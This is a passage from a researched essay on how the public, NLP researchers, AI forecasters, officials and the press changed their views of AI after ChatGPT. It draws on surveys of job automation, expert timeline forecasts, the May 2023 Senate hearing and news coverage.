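| Supports it with current AI | 30 |
| Supports it only if AI is better and cheaper | 28 |
| Doesn't support it even then, but doesn't find it morally off-limits | 30 |
| Finds it morally off-limits | 12 |

Friis and Riley concluded that for most occupations, resistance comes from concerns about performance that fade as AI improves, but their figures support a weaker claim. The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with current AI and 58 per cent with better and cheaper AI. It still did not support automating the other 42 per cent, which is three-fifths of the occupations it resisted at first, although only a minority of these faced resistance strong enough to count as repugnance.

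*People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article, describes people as ambivalent about automating the jobs where improvements in AI were not enough to win their support. Examples include bakers, sports medicine physicians and nuclear reactor operators. People's reasons probably differed by job. They may not trust any promise that a machine will run a reactor flawlessly, while some like to know that a baker made the bread.

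Moral objections to AI were concentrated in a few kinds of work. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64 and administrative law judges 5.62, while file clerks scored 2.17. Athletes scored 5.52 and are the clearest example of why performance can be irrelevant. A motorcycle can already beat every sprinter, but nobody wants to enter one in the Olympics. People also objected to AI doing artists' work, which agrees with the experiments on labelled art.

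Unease about machines in caring roles predates 2023 and extends beyond the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitudes in many countries, cites research from 2018 in which Japanese respondents opposed AI in child-rearing and personal care. The review found that people worried mainly about losing jobs, privacy and control, and that they also had ethical concerns in particular settings.

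People were much more comfortable with AI as an assistant. About 94 per cent favoured using current AI to help humans do their work, and nearly 96 per cent favoured using the imagined future version this way. Hollywood's writers had settled for a similar arrangement in 2023.

The Harvard survey is weaker evidence about self-interest. Its questions did not cover the automation of participants' own jobs, and Riley expected that people might be less comfortable once automation was no longer hypothetical. Most participants were judging these jobs as customers, who gain when a service gets better and cheaper, whereas a translator who fears for her livelihood would find the same improvement alarming. The results for individual occupations are also somewhat uncertain. Each participant rated ten jobs, which produced 23,570 pairs of ratings, but only about 25 people on average judged each job. That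 is enough to compare clergy with file clerks, but not to rank clergy above childcare workers.

### Why the findings seem to clash

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that proof of benefit wouldn't change the minds of most people who already opposed a use of AI. Friis and Riley averaged over everyone, including people with no objection, and found that such proof would nearly double the number of occupations people were willing to automate. The findings can both be right because they cover different groups.

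Suppose that 20 people in 100 oppose AI in some job, and that 12 of the 20 would never change their minds. Most opponents are then immovable, but the other 88 people either have no objection or could drop it, so the average rating may still shift to support when AI improves. In the moralisation surveys, outright opposition ranged from 6 to 44 per cent. If just over half of those opponents were immovable, they made up about 3 per cent of the public for the least controversial use and 22 per cent for the most controversial.

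The studies also covered different things. The moralisation surveys covered AI art, AI companions and legal AI, which resemble the work of artists, therapists and judges. Friis and Riley found that people wanted to keep those jobs for humans. If the surveys had covered filing or switchboards, they would probably have recorded fewer opponents and less conviction. The two sets of results agree fairly well where they overlap.

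The 12 per cent figure may still understate how important principle was in the 2023 backlash, because it counts every occupation equally. Much of the organised opposition came from artists, whose work the public was unusually reluctant to hand over to machines.

A better test would ask people how much AI would have to improve before they accepted it. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered such an experiment in May, with about 1,500 American adults. They planned to ask about uses such as autonomous weapons and AI judges, and to find the smallest improvement in performance, equal treatment or cost that would lead each person to support each use. Someone whom no improvement would persuade would be objecting on principle. The plan also includes a donation task with real money, which should reveal more than stated opinions.

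### Several reasons at once

Asking whether an objection is practical or moral may force people who have both kinds of reason to choose one. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, let people give several reasons. They analysed answers from 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from having a romantic relationship with a robot to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Each participant saw 12 of these and ticked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. Participants then rated how acceptable each one was from one to seven.

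Together, the five qualities predicted very accurately which uses people found acceptable. People clearly cared about risk and benefit, which are practical matters. But they also cared about dishonesty, which a more capable AI might make worse, and about accountability, because an AI judge can't be held responsible for its mistakes even if it makes fewer of them. "Unnatural" is the quality closest to Bratton's account, though someone can find a thing unnatural without grieving over it.

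Participants may have ticked "risky" because they already disliked a use of AI, so this study can't rule out rationalisation either. But its findings make it less reasonable to assume that anyone who gives more than one reason is rationalising. Many signers of the pause letter also had several worries at once, and few people would call a patient irrational for refusing an operation because it was dangerous, expensive and unlikely to work.

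Most of this research came after 2023, and attitudes may have hardened as AI spread. But safety was already a common concern in 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 72.4 per cent of participants surveyed that year agreed that AI safety was among the world's most important issues. In the same survey, 47.9 per cent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI, so at least 5 per cent agreed with both. As with the other polls on extinction, agreement is weak evidence that people feared AI enough to oppose it.

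### Who feared for their jobs

Just after ChatGPT's release, the workers whose jobs AI could affect most were not the most worried about it, which suggests that people didn't oppose AI mainly to protect their own livelihoods. Pew Research Center's *Workers’ views on the risk of AI to their jobs* (2023) reports that in its December 2022 survey, 19 per cent of workers expected AI to help them personally more than it hurt them over the next 20 years. Seventeen per cent expected more hurt than help, 34 per cent expected equal amounts, and 31 per cent weren't sure.

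Workers in information and technology, one of the more exposed industries, were much more hopeful. Thirty-two per cent expected AI to help more than hurt, and only 11 per cent expected the reverse. In hospitality, services and the arts, 14 per cent expected more help than hurt and 40 per cent were unsure. Because that category includes both waiters and illustrators, these figures can't be used to determine what artists thought.

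This result is weaker evidence against the self-interest account than it seems. Quartz's *US workers in industries more exposed to AI* explains that Pew counted a job as exposed if AI could either replace or assist the worker. A programmer might reasonably have expected to be assisted. Exposed workers also tended to have more education and higher pay, so they may have expected to find other work easily. Most importantly, the survey took place from 12 to 18 December, when few people had had time to discover what ChatGPT might do to their jobs.

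But later surveys also found that people worried more about other people's jobs than their own. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A new poll reveals what Americans fear about AI taking their jobs* found that in 2023 most Americans weren't worried that AI would take their own job. They thought AI was most likely to hurt journalism and customer service. Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a later survey of more than 1,500 American workers, found that 24 per cent considered AI a threat to their own career and 42 per cent considered it a threat to jobs in general.

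The Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation, then examined what predicted these worries. Workers who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to see it as a threat to jobs in general, and 18 points more likely to see it as a threat to their own career. People who thought that America no longer valued hard work, that good jobs were hard to find, or that their own career was disappointing were 18 to 26 points more likely to think AI threatened jobs in general. Age, education and party made no clear difference to worry about jobs in general, but workers earning less than $50,000 a year were more worried about both jobs in general and their own career.

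The group used a statistical model to compare these influences. Pessimistic beliefs accounted for a little under half of the variation in worry that the model could explain, use of AI for about 37 per cent, and all the personal characteristics together for about 16 per cent. The group suggested that using AI might calm people by showing them its limits. Eriksson and colleagues likewise found that people with more experience of AI accepted more uses of it. But worry could also lead people to avoid AI. The moralisation research gives some reason to think so, because it found that people opposed AI months before they refused to use it.

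Records from freelance platforms support the illustrators and translators who said they were losing work. But too few people feared for their own jobs for that to explain most of the public's concern. A worker who thinks AI will ruin other people's careers but not hers is worried about something other than her own income. She may care about those people, or she may already believe that the economy treats workers badly and expect employers to use AI in the same way.

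## How experts changed their minds about what AI can do

When ChatGPT was released in late 2022, most workers could only guess how it would affect their jobs, but researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how to make computers handle human language, found out within days. It could do much of what they had spent years writing specialised programs to do. They also left better records than most experts. Some had surveyed the field six months before the release, and others later described how their opinions changed.

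### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, run in May and June 2022. Respondents rated a series of statements on a four-point scale from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral option. They then guessed what share of their peers would agree with each statement. Comparing the guesses with the answers shows where researchers were wrong about one another.

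One statement concerned scaling, which means training the same kind of model with more computing power and data. Respondents judged whether scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the resources that could exist this century. Only 17 per cent agreed, while the average guess was that 47 per cent would. This was the largest gap in the survey.

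| Statement | Agreed (%) | Average guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing methods could solve practically any important problem | 17 | 47 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51 | 49 |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72 | 58 |
| The field focuses too much on scores in standard tests | 88 | 65 |
| NLP should take more from neighbouring sciences | 82 | 53 |

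The results cover 327 people who had co-written at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified. Americans made up 58 per cent of the respondents but only 35 per cent of the members of the field's professional association. This probably affected the results, since 61 per cent of respondents in the United States thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 per cent of those in Europe.

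The 30-point gap on scaling probably overstates how wrong people were. Respondents guessed in bands of 20 points, and Michael and colleagues counted each guess as the middle of its band, so no guess could count as less than 10 per cent. People with no idea would also scatter their guesses over the whole range and pull the average towards 50 per cent. The average guess would then overstate the popularity of any very unpopular opinion.

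Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar, but the average guess at that share was between 12 and 19 points lower. A tendency to guess close to 50% can't explain this error, because the guess was further from 50% than the true figure. Researchers really did overestimate their colleagues' faith in scaling and underestimate their faith in linguistics. Those who felt completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average.

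### Whether ChatGPT exposed a hidden opinion

When people misjudge what others think, a common opinion can stay hidden. Someone who believes she is in a minority says little, and her silence makes people who agree with her think they are alone too. A public event may then show them how many others agree, and opinion seems to change overnight although few people have changed their minds. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why the eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including people who took part. Michael and colleagues worried about a milder form of this silence, in which a young researcher avoids a topic she thinks important because she expects her peers to dismiss it.

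The idea that ChatGPT only freed researchers to say what they already thought doesn't explain what happened in NLP after November 2022. Researchers had underestimated how many of their colleagues were sceptical about scaling, so more sceptics should have come forward to say that scaling would never be enough. Instead, many researchers said that LLMs worked better than they had expected. And they had guessed almost exactly how many colleagues thought a text-only model could understand language, which the field had argued about for two years.

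The survey may still help explain the volume of criticism from inside the field. Seventy-four per cent of respondents thought private firms had too much influence over NLP, and they underestimated support for that view by more than 15 points. The results appeared in 2022, and critics who read them would have learned that more colleagues agreed with them than they had thought, and so had a reason to speak more freely when journalists began calling. Only a second survey with the same questions could show how much of the later criticism was new opinion.

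### The habit of understating success

Samuel Bowman, who was teaching at New York University at the time, helped to write the Metasurvey. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), he argued that NLP researchers had grown so tired of hype that they were understating what AI systems could do. One of his examples was a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang made reading-comprehension programs give wrong answers by adding a distracting sentence to the passage. Researchers went on citing this failure as if it described current systems, even after newer models had become much better at the same test.

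Each such citation may fairly correct an exaggerated advertisement, but someone who reads only these corrections will underestimate the technology. Bowman feared that researchers who made such citations would lose their credibility and be badly prepared for the harm that working systems could do, though he was not defending the companies' claims.

His argument is a little hard to reconcile with the Metasurvey. If papers habitually understated what LLMs could do, their readers should have overestimated how sceptical their colleagues were, but they underestimated it. Perhaps researchers formed their views of the models from papers but got their impression of their colleagues from Twitter, where more than three-quarters of the Metasurvey's respondents followed the field and enthusiasts for scaling were loud. Underclaiming could then help to explain why ChatGPT came as a shock, even if underclaiming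 didn't mislead researchers about their peers.

### From transformers to ChatGPT

For a 2025 oral history, Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about the years since summer 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University heard one of the Google researchers present it at a workshop in New York. She recalled that he almost teased the audience about how little the design owed to insight into language, and that most of the audience concluded it was "all just hacks". R. Thomas McCoy's research team discussed whether to look into transformers and decided that they would not last.

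Opinions differed even within one reading group at the University of Texas. Nazneen Rajani, a doctoral student, thought the transformer looked like a turning point, but her supervisor, Ray Mooney, was unimpressed. He still considers it the wrong way to think about language, but he told Quanta he hadn't realised then that a conceptually wrong model could do amazing things with enough data.

In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor. Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford, planned to show his research group that it was a "party trick". He expected it to fail logic questions, which would show that it had only memorised its impressive answers. After trying more than once, he had to tell the group that he was wrong. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania gave GPT-3 the tasks that his recent doctoral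 students had worked on. He thought he could now reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he described the experience as a "career-existential crisis".

Both men had changed their minds more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of their colleagues had not, partly because they had avoided studying GPT-3. OpenAI kept the model's code private and charged for access, and Bowman recalled that people in the field frowned on papers that were mainly about it. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen considered writing another test for such models, but decided that she would be testing a company's product for free. The objection was reasonable, since researchers can't properly repeat an experiment on a product whose workings are secret, but it also kept them away from the evidence most likely to change their minds.

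By 2022, the octopus and parrot arguments had divided the field, and students felt they had to pick a side. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, received the Metasurvey that year at his first big conference. He thought people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence sounded like "nutcases", and he dismissed them.

A leading natural language processing (NLP) conference opened about a week after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI remembered dread and confusion there. Someone asked whether it would be the last NLP conference, and over lunch everybody wanted to know what was left to work on. Rajani had just given a keynote there when her manager at the AI company Hugging Face called to say it had fired some of its researchers and the rest would now build models like ChatGPT. At Princeton, a student asked the linguist Christiane Fellbaum to explain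 a paper with her name on it. ChatGPT had written the paper, but she was trying to remember writing it when the student burst out laughing.

Doctoral students suffered most. Some formed support groups, and others slowed down or became cynical, though Dugan knew of nobody who gave up. Naomi Saphra and her colleagues opened their 2023 paper *First Tragedy, then Parse* by saying that many NLP researchers were having an "existential crisis". As reassurance, they pointed out that academics had also felt shut out in 2005, when companies began to build translation systems from far more text than any university could process. That gap in resources narrowed with time. They therefore advised researchers to work on problems that would outlast the current gap, such as how to test models realistically and how to handle languages with little written text.

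### Where grief fits and where it doesn't

The researchers' dread, cynicism and support groups sound like grief, and the word seems fair for a student whose dissertation had become pointless. But they had lost projects and prospects, while the loss Bratton described was of the uniqueness of the human mind. Callison-Burch remarked that it helps to have tenure when something like this happens. Tenure protects a professor's income, but it would be little comfort to someone mourning the loss Bratton described.

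"Denial" fits these experts poorly. Potts expected GPT-3 to fail, but he tested it and reported the result to his colleagues, as a scientist should. The people who expected little of transformers in 2017 were wrong, but most new designs come to nothing, so that forecast is usually right. The word fits better for those who chose not to look at GPT-3, though even they had a reason that was sensible as well as convenient.

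Some researchers were never persuaded that much had changed, which is not in itself evidence of denial. Rogers told Quanta that the only reason to be upset was if you believed the problem of language was solved, and she didn't think it was. Emily Bender still considered the shift to chatbots a dead end.

Enthusiasts could be just as defensive. In late 2023 Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, were very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. People who had done no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly. This had never happened to her before, and she said it was almost as if she had "hurt their baby". So an emotional response to evidence about AI doesn't show that someone feels replaced by it.

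The interviewees were recalling events from years earlier, and they knew by then who had been right. Some may have exaggerated their surprise or their foresight. Two of the 19, Bowman and Julian Michael, had also written the Metasurvey, so the two records are not fully independent. Still, most have no obvious reason to invent stories in which they were wrong.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

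Researchers in the rest of AI also revised their expectations. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares answers from before ChatGPT's release (June to August 2022) with answers from after it (October 2023).

Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were to assume that science continued without major disruption, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Other respondents answered a similar question about when every occupation could be fully automated.

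| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines outperform humans at every task | Even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date moved by 13 years in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The change is too large to be chance, and as far as the researchers could tell, it did not come from a change in who took part. In 2023 they invited authors from six venues instead of two, but the newcomers' opinions were similar to everyone else's. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put the response rate at 15 per cent, which is fairly normal for a survey of this size.

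The dates deserve much less trust than the change in them. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the forecasts for the two were almost 70 years apart in 2023. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of being reached, and the other half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 or 50 years. For machines outperforming humans at every task, the forecast for an even chance was 17 years with the first form and 34 with the second. But both surveys used both forms, and even 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

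Grace and colleagues produced these dates by fitting a curve to each person's three estimates and then averaging the curves, so the dates are not a typical respondent's answer either. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement, so another analyst could get different dates from the same answers.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay for school. Compared with 2022, respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates for 21 tasks and later dates for 11, and the average date was only one year earlier. These dates had less room to move, since people already expected AI to do most of the tasks within a decade. Even so, ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have changed researchers' general view of where AI was going more than their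 estimates of what it would do next.

Most researchers also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed with one another. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much their views on the timing differed from a typical AI researcher's, only 10 per cent said "a lot", though individual forecasts ranged from a few years to far beyond the end of the century.

### Hinton and Hofstadter

Each survey polled different people, so the results can't show how any one person's views changed. But two famous researchers explained at length in 2023 why they had changed their minds.

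Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times that May that he had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or even longer to become smarter than people. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views. For decades he had built neural networks partly to understand the brain, and he had assumed the brain was the better learner. He now doubted this for two reasons.

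Hinton's first reason was that GPT-4 held hundreds of times as much knowledge as any person, even though an LLM had at most about one trillion connections and a brain has about 100 trillion. He inferred that backpropagation, the method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, might be better than whatever the brain does. His second reason was that a digital model can run as thousands of identical copies. Each copy can learn something different and share it with the others at once, whereas people have to teach one another slowly.

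The second reason is the stronger one. GPT-4 had also read more than a person could in many lifetimes, so its greater knowledge doesn't prove that it learned more from each page. Hinton replied that a trained LLM can pick up a new task from a few examples, much as people do. Whether or not that reply is right, he gave reasons that other scientists could check and dispute.

Hinton also told the Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This is very close to what Bratton called acceptance. But Hinton left Google and spent the following months warning people about AI, which doesn't really fit what Bratton meant by acquiescence.

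Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds and machines. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist about trick questions that he and a friend had asked GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

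A year later, in a podcast interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said it was traumatic when "core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had long thought that machines as intelligent as humans were very far away, but he now feared that they would soon leave people behind. He thought about this every day, and it depressed him and made him feel diminished.

Hofstadter's case is the best evidence for Bratton's theory. He used the language of trauma without being prompted by a list of stages, he had lost a belief about human beings, and he was not defending a threatened job. But his sadness came from changing his mind, so it can't have caused the change. He had found GPT-3 foolish, then watched the technology improve faster than he had thought possible, and became unhappy about what he now believed. He also remained critical of some LLM output, and that summer he complained in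 The Atlantic that an essay GPT-4 had generated in his voice was nothing like him.

### Forecasts up to 2026

Even after revising their forecasts in 2023, most experts expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, most obviously in mathematics. In that year's survey, researchers thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium problems. In a later survey in the series, in December 2024, their median estimate was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) came closer. Its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November.

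This affects how harshly to judge the sceptics of 2023. Someone who doubted then that AI would soon prove great theorems agreed with most published AI researchers, including many who were building the technology. Calling that doubt denial would mean saying that most of the field was in denial too. The surveys don't support the absolute claim that an LLM could never do such things, because researchers did expect machines to do them eventually.

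Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared many forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated it even more. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it. These findings support Todd's own 2025 argument that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he reported that he had also underestimated some progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also acknowledged that most forecasters had been right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far.

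Other comparisons found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* agrees about the tests, but notes that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much AI would matter to the public. These forecasters already expected rapid progress, with a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, so they were not typical of the profession.

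The most useful recent evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which compares a panel's forecasts from summer 2025 with its answers to the same questions in April and May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an eight and agriculture a nine. The experts' average rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, and nearly three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than a point in either direction.

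AI improved faster than the panel expected. The institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR announced that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

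The same experts did not expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI, soon. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work they do, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and if so, expected them to agree in 2050. That is three years later than the 2023 survey's date for machines outperforming humans at everything, including physical work. Forecasts therefore did not keep moving steadily earlier after the 13-year jump, but because the surveys asked different people different questions, the later date doesn't mean that experts had become more cautious.

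A small group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, best known for an aggressive scenario called *AI 2027*, have changed their minds much faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One of his reasons was that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every four months. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical speed. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. They admitted that they had written the update in haste and might have made mistakes in their model.

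## Whether elites and the press led the public

Many researchers revised their views of AI after testing ChatGPT or GPT-4 themselves. Most Americans had probably tried neither, and in late March 2023 most still knew little or nothing about ChatGPT. Yet by August about half were more concerned than excited about AI. They may have learned to worry from researchers, executives and senators, whose warnings reporters spread. Or they may have formed their own opinions, with politicians and editors following them.

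### Experts and the public

Americans did not adopt the typical AI expert's view of AI, which was much more positive than their own. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared two Pew surveys from 2024, one of 5,410 adults and one of 1,013 AI experts. The experts were authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024.

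| View | Public (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51 | 15 |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24 | 76 |
| AI will have a good effect on how people do their jobs | 23 | 73 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64 | 39 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57 | 37 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | about 60 | 56 |
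| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 59 | 55 |
| Little or no confidence that government will regulate AI well | 62 | 53 |

The two groups were about 50 points apart on jobs and personal benefit, but less than ten on oversight. Neither group trusted companies or the government. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, asked "Who's supposed to do it then?" when she discussed this with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

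The public wasn't repeating the experts' forecasts about particular jobs either. Sixty-two per cent of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public. The public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors.

The experts who answered may be more enthusiastic about AI than those who didn't. Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 people to get its 1,013 responses, and began offering a $25 gift card after the first invitations produced very few. But the full list would be as worried as the public only if about 56 per cent of those who didn't respond were mainly concerned, compared with 15 per cent of those who did, which seems unlikely.

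The experts also disagreed with one another. Sixty per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39 per cent of those in business. Sixty-three per cent of the men thought AI would be good for the country, as did 36 per cent of the women.

Americans therefore didn't take their views from experts as a group. But they may have listened to a few famous, alarmed experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, who got far more attention in 2023 than an ordinary conference speaker.

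### Local officials and chief executives

Local politicians count as elites, but most know little more about AI than their neighbours do. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats.

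The officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022, 37 per cent expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be positive and 35 per cent negative. A year later, 22 per cent expected a positive effect and 55 per cent a negative one.

It is less clear whether the officials had learned anything specific. In the main analysis, their expectations about particular effects, such as surveillance or job losses, did not change significantly. That would be consistent with their having absorbed a general message that AI was dangerous and needed rules. But Hatz and colleagues had counted every "I don't know" as a neutral answer. When they used a statistical model to fill in those answers instead, they found that officials had become significantly more pessimistic about the economy, democracy and misinformation.

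The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show which officials changed their minds. Both were funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the effective altruist funders that Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses of spreading alarm, though the questions were the same in both years. More than half of the officials felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make any soon. They seem to have been following the debate more than leading opinion.

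The same may be true of many chief executives. *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, Egan's report for CNN, covers a survey of 119 of them at a Yale University event in June 2023. Eight per cent said AI could destroy humanity within five years, and another 34 per cent said within ten. The other 58 per cent said this could never happen and that they were not worried.

This was a small group at what Fortune (2023) described as an invitation-only summit, and their answers are hard to reconcile. In a separate question, 58 per cent said that people were not overstating the potential catastrophe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16 per cent thought both that AI could never destroy humanity and that people were not overstating the danger, perhaps because they had a smaller catastrophe in mind. The survey took place only weeks after the extinction statement, so the executives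 may have been repeating a warning they had just read.

### The Senate hearing

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 with a recording of what sounded like his own voice complaining that technology outpaces regulation. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked senators to imagine that the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender, according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

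Blumenthal said his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs. He quoted an old remark by Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied that he expected GPT-4 to automate some jobs entirely and to create better ones. Gary Marcus, another witness, then pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment, and that he had not told the senators what his worst fear was.

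This exchange doesn't fit well with the theory that the public got its fears from elites. Altman had once warned about human survival, and Blumenthal turned that into a warning about work. Most Americans had already said in a Monmouth poll in January that they were worried about work.

Several speakers also regretted how Congress had handled social media. Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment", and Marcus said the country had acted too slowly. Courthouse News described the mood as cooperative and both parties as alarmed about AI.

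The witnesses proposed different remedies. Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of ability. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before release and an international body to research AI safety. Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, pressed the witnesses about elections and about companies' legal liability, according to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

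Most of Monmouth's respondents had already favoured an agency in January, so voters didn't get the idea from the senators. Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". This suggests that Congress was following public attention, though politicians have an obvious reason to say they are answering public demand. In September, after he and Hawley had announced a plan for legislation, Senator Richard Blumenthal said there was "a deep appetite, indeed a hunger" for rules, according to his office.

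### What changed in the news

The best evidence on the press comes from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. They came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India.

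The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although Ryazanov and colleagues report a tenfold increase in their abstract. They found the articles using Google Search, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller.

They then used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described. The word "warning", for example, implies that somebody is warning about something. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. References to warnings tripled as a share of all labels, and the articles more often mentioned leaders and reported what people said.

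Two readers also checked 400 of the sentences about danger by hand. They judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 and 31 per cent of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release, and in 64 and 67.5 per cent of those from after it. In the other sentences, AI was often neutral or was helping against some other danger.

Articles with danger-related language increased mainly because the volume of coverage grew, and less because its tone darkened. The 18 sites together published about 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT's release and about 377 after it. If the share of such articles had stayed the same, there would still have been about 317 a month. A casual news reader would therefore have come across far more talk of danger even if reporters' attitudes to AI had not changed.

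Much of this talk was about fraud, cheating and other misuse, but the share of sentences about danger that mentioned vague or unspecified threats roughly doubled. The number of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, the idea closest to the extinction debate, grew from 15 to 100, but their share of all articles stayed at about 1.9 per cent.

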